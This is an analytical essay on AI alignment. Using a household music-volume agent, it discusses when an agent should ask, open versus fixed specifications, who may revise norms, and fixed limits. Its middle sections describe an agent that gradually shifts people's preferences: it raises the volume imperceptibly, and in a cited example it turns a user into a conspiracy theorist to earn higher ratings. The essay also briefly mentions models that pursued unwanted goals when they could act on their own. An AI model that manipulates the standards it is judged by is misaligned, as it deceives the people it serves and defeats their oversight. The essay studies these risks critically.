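If a question costs *k*, asking is best when *p* lies between *k* and 1 − *k*/4:

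| Cost of asking | Ask if *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.975 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.825 |
| 0.8 or more | never |

As the penalty for asking rises, the lower limit moves four times as fast as the upper one, because needless silence misses a gain of 1 while unwelcome music brings a loss of 4. The agent therefore mostly replaces questions with silence. The penalty also depends on the situation, since asking a resident who is standing by the speakers is almost no trouble, but asking a sleeping parent whether the music would wake them causes the disturbance the question was meant to prevent.

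The calculation assumes that answers are true. If residents sometimes say "it's fine" out of politeness, and any answer is right only 90% of the time, the range of *p* in which a question with a penalty of 0.3 is worth asking shrinks to between about 0.54 and 0.89. A resident also can't answer for the neighbour, and answers go out of date. Suppose a resident says yes, and each week there is a 2% chance that the household has stopped agreeing. After four weeks *p* has fallen to 0.922, which is low enough to make asking again worthwhile even if the answer is used only for that evening. If the answer will be used for many evenings, it is worth asking sooner.

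An agent also has to judge accurately how sure to be. If it puts *p* at 0.95 when 0.7 would be accurate, it plays without asking and loses 0.5 on average, when asking would have gained 0.4. The four language models that misjudged mumbling at the movies in 2025 all erred in the same direction, and an agent confident in such a judgement would not ask.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a related skill, recognising when a rule isn't enough. It used 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner can't be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, everyone involved would gain if the agent broke the rule. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models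 told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected were nearly always right, but produced far more text. When the model could choose its method, it simulated a negotiation more often for hard cases, and both its accuracy and the amount of text it produced fell in between.

That is encouraging, but Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and they designed the hard cases so that a simulated negotiation would find the answer. Models also scored well for working out what an absent person would agree to. A model that does this well might still fail to ask the person when they are available.

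### Spizzirri's argument against closure

The calculation assumes that a party and a child's sleep belong on one scale, at 1 and −4. *The Specification Trap* objects to this assumption in assistance games, which allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but not for the possibility that the person has none. Its author, Austin Spizzirri of Belmont University, argues that trouble begins when people close a specification to revision. The April 2026 version bases this claim on three premises.

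One premise is David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. So a record of people's choices, however long, can't establish what they ought to choose. That applies equally to this year's choices and next year's, so it gives no reason to prefer an open specification, and Spizzirri concedes that openness would not solve the problem. A household can avoid this problem by agreeing that the residents' considered verdict decides what is too loud in their home. People can dispute that principle, but a fixed specification can include it as easily as an open one.

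Another premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure, so no way of weighting them is correct. Spizzirri accepts that a machine can keep a list of options that are each best in some respect, but points out that it must eventually pick one. An open system must also pick one. Its choice would be easier to revise, but if no weighting is correct, revising the choice can't make it more correct. Berlin's view is a good reason to let the dancers and the parents settle their conflict themselves, but it doesn't show that whatever they settle on will go out of date.

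The remaining premise does concern time. The frame problem, in its broad sense, is the difficulty of working out which facts are relevant to a task. Spizzirri extends it to values, arguing that a machine changes the world it works in, and the words in its specification then stop fitting. For example, "consent" once meant that a user had explicitly approved something. If an assistant builds an emotional bond with users and they approve things because of it, the word covers two situations that whoever wrote the specification had no need to separate. The household agent could do something similar by playing a steady hiss in the bedroom to mask the party. The child would sleep, but it is unclear whether the bedroom would count as quiet.

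In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) deny that the frame problem applies to agents built on language models. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Engineers once expected to have to spell out such distinctions, but a language model already has the knowledge and can be told to behave as a human cleaner would. They are right about wrappers and phones, but people settled that case long ago. Spizzirri is concerned with cases that nobody has settled yet, because the machine has only just created them.

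So of the three premises, only the extended frame problem supports the claim about closure, and it supports reading C, that no fixed specification stays right. Spizzirri would reply that the premises work together, since each known remedy for one problem depends on something that another rules out. This may make the problems harder to solve, but Spizzirri admits that it doesn't prove every closed approach must fail.

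Spizzirri thinks repeatedly amending the specification helps, but calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot" because the machine still pursues a fixed target between amendments. On this view, to avoid a fixed target, a system must be able to revise both its aims and the concepts in which it understands them, without waiting to be retrained. That is much more than reading C requires. If a household's standard changes twice a year and the residents review the rules every week, the rules are out of date for about seven days in the year. That would be tolerable for music, but not for a machine that could do serious damage within the week. Spizzirri worries that more capable systems will exploit the gap faster than people can close it.

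There is little evidence yet on whether the more ambitious kind of openness would work. Spizzirri cites an experiment in which leading models pursued unwanted goals once they had tools and could act on their own, but it included no open system for comparison, so closure is only one possible cause. Spizzirri says a closed system would refute the paper's argument if it stayed aligned as it became more capable, met new conditions and acted more independently. Spizzirri also grants that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution, and that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside supervision, a description that fits a volume control well.

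### An agent that changes what people will accept

A machine that takes its standard from people can score well by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which a person's reward function can change, partly because of what the machine does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. It loses 100 points the first time because Bob dislikes them, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points each time after that. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best plan is always to convert him.

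The household agent could do the same with noise. Suppose the residents rate an evening of music at 60 dB(A) as 1, would rate one at 75 dB(A) as −4, and rate silence as 0 throughout. The agent raises the volume by half a decibel a night for 30 nights. Most people can't hear a change that small, so nobody notices any single step, but the residents find these evenings slightly tiresome and rate them as 0. By the end they are used to 75 dB(A) and rate it as 2, while they would find 60 dB(A) dull and rate it as 0. Compared with staying at 60 dB(A), the agent has lost 30 points by then, but it gains one point every evening afterwards and makes up the loss on the sixtieth evening from the start.

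Whether this plan looks good over 100 evenings depends on whose ratings count:

| Standard used to judge every evening | Stay at 60 | Accustom the household to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The one residents hold that evening | 100 | 140 |
| The one they hold at the end | 100 | about 170 |
| The one they held at the start | 100 | about −330 |

The plan looks best when everything is judged by the final standard, because by then the residents no longer mind the tiresome evenings. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

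The original standard rules the plan out, but an agent bound to it would go on playing at 60 dB(A) even if the residents later came to prefer 50 for good reasons of their own. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that following someone's original wishes can make the person miserable. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

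Making the agent more short-sighted helps in the noise example, because the plan's gains don't outweigh its losses within 60 evenings. But short-sightedness can cause other problems. A video site that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, because it ignores the trust viewers lose over time.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives is still attractive for a household. It allows a plan only if the plan is at least as good as the machine doing nothing under every standard the residents might come to hold. If ratings change evenly between 60 and 75 dB(A), a steady volume from 60 to 63 is allowed, and the plan to accustom the household to louder music is ruled out. But if residents who had got used to loud music would rather have silence than anything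 below 70, no volume would satisfy both their current and later standards, so the machine could never play music.

These objectives don't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary change of mind. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, blame the practice of recording only what people prefer, since changing your mind and giving in to pressure both appear as a new ranking. They want machines to record why people hold a value. Suppose the agent's record shows that a family likes quiet dinners because they talk. If the music has gradually become louder and the family has stopped talking, the agent has grounds to mention it. If they now spend the evening dancing, the old reason no longer applies. Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

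The noise example also weakens one of the arguments in *The Specification Trap*. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system's values might drift from people's, or that someone might manipulate how they develop, but argues that people can observe and correct the process, as they do with children. This is less reassuring when the observers' own standards are changing too, because after two months at 75 dB(A) the residents would inspect the agent and find nothing wrong.

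### Who may revise the standard

If a standard stays open, somebody has to decide whose objections can change it. For Leibo and colleagues, that depends on the relationship between the people involved. They define a norm as behaviour that a community generally encourages, either by approving of it or by disapproving of the alternative. One person can change a great deal among family and friends, but changing a norm among strangers takes people acting together. So a resident could change the household's own rules, but could not decide alone what the neighbours should put up with.

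Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that a society needs shared goals. People live together despite lasting disagreements because they have ways of settling conflicts that even the losers accept as legitimate. For the dancers and the parents, this means finding a procedure both can live with, such as taking turns, rather than deciding how much a child's sleep should count. Leibo and colleagues would let each community adjust its own copy of a model, using members' approval and disapproval as evidence, including emotional cues that the machine infers.

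Learning from reactions suits tacit standards, because people can wince at a noise without explaining what is wrong with it. But the speech models that detected frustration in people's voices no better than chance would miss many of these reactions. Relying on reactions also makes the machine harder to predict. A visitor can't look up a norm that exists only as a history of reactions, and agents in two houses on the same street may behave differently. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that approval and disapproval can also stabilise bad behaviour.

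*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a more explicit method. A chatbot interviews people about a situation and asks what they pay attention to when they choose. It turns each answer into a "values card", leaving out anything that matters only as a means to an end. Participants then read short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the move becomes a link in a "moral graph", which ranks the values for each kind of situation. In a house with a sleeping child, for instance, "let guests feel the music" might rank below "find fun that won't wake anyone".

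In this method, any participant can propose a value, and a majority can promote it. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans on three contentious questions, including what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The result had 85 values and 100 links, and 89% of participants thought their value was placed fairly. The typical participant needed about 15 minutes, which is manageable for a national survey but long for a dispute over one song.

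The graph is more predictable than a history of reactions, because anyone can see which value ranks highest in a situation and trace it back to the people who proposed it. But it is unclear how much the situation mattered, since participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were too general to depend on the situation. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so its effect on behaviour was unknown.

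The stories are a weakness too, because GPT-4 wrote them and was told to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. This is a milder form of the danger in the noise example, because a machine helps produce the verdicts that will later guide machines.

Levine and colleagues start from contractualism, the view that the right decision is the one the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. One way to make this precise is to work out what each party gains compared with having no agreement, multiply those gains, and choose the option with the largest product. Suppose that at 75 dB(A) the dancers gain 5 and the parents gain nothing, and at 65 dB(A) each side gains 2. Adding the gains favours 75, by 5 to 4, but multiplying them favours 65, by 4 to 0, because the product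 is zero if either side gains nothing.

Real negotiations take time, so a machine can also simulate one or use a stored rule that stands in for past agreements. Levine and colleagues propose that the machine should pick the method with the highest expected benefit after accounting for the time and effort it takes. By the same reasoning, the machine should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve the agreement enough to justify the time and effort of asking.

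In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but on New Year's Eve all the affected neighbours come to the party and agree to a late night. A police officer who didn't know this would enforce the ban, whereas a machine that did could make an exception. The neighbours' actual agreement is evidence that they have revised the rule for one night, which is a much better reason to depart from it than simulated consent. An agent might turn the music up because it predicted that a neighbour would agree, and a neighbour who was counting on silence after ten couldn't have known beforehand that it would. Of the three proposals, this one could make a written rule the least dependable. A household could limit the damage by allowing exceptions only when people have actually agreed, and using simulations to decide whom to ask.

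### When to keep a fixed limit

Some losses are so large that asking first can't justify the risk. Suppose playing at a very high volume gains 1 if it is safe and loses 400 if it permanently damages someone's hearing. The agent thinks the probability that it is safe is 0.95, and a resident whose answers are right 90% of the time says it is safe. The probability rises to about 0.994, but the expected value of playing is still about −1.3. Since no likely answer would change the decision, the agent may as well follow a fixed volume cap without asking. The absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution make sense for similar reasons.

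A fixed limit is also better when nobody is available to ask, when the harm would be over before anyone could object, or when people such as bar owners need to know in advance what will get them into trouble.

The noise example suggests that fixed limits can also restrict how far a machine moves an otherwise open standard. The residents could forbid the agent to raise its usual evening volume by more than 2 dB(A) a year unless one of them asks it to. They could still change their minds about music, and the agent could turn it up for a party. But they would have to adopt the limit before the volume started to rise, because once they were used to 75 dB(A), they would see no need for it.
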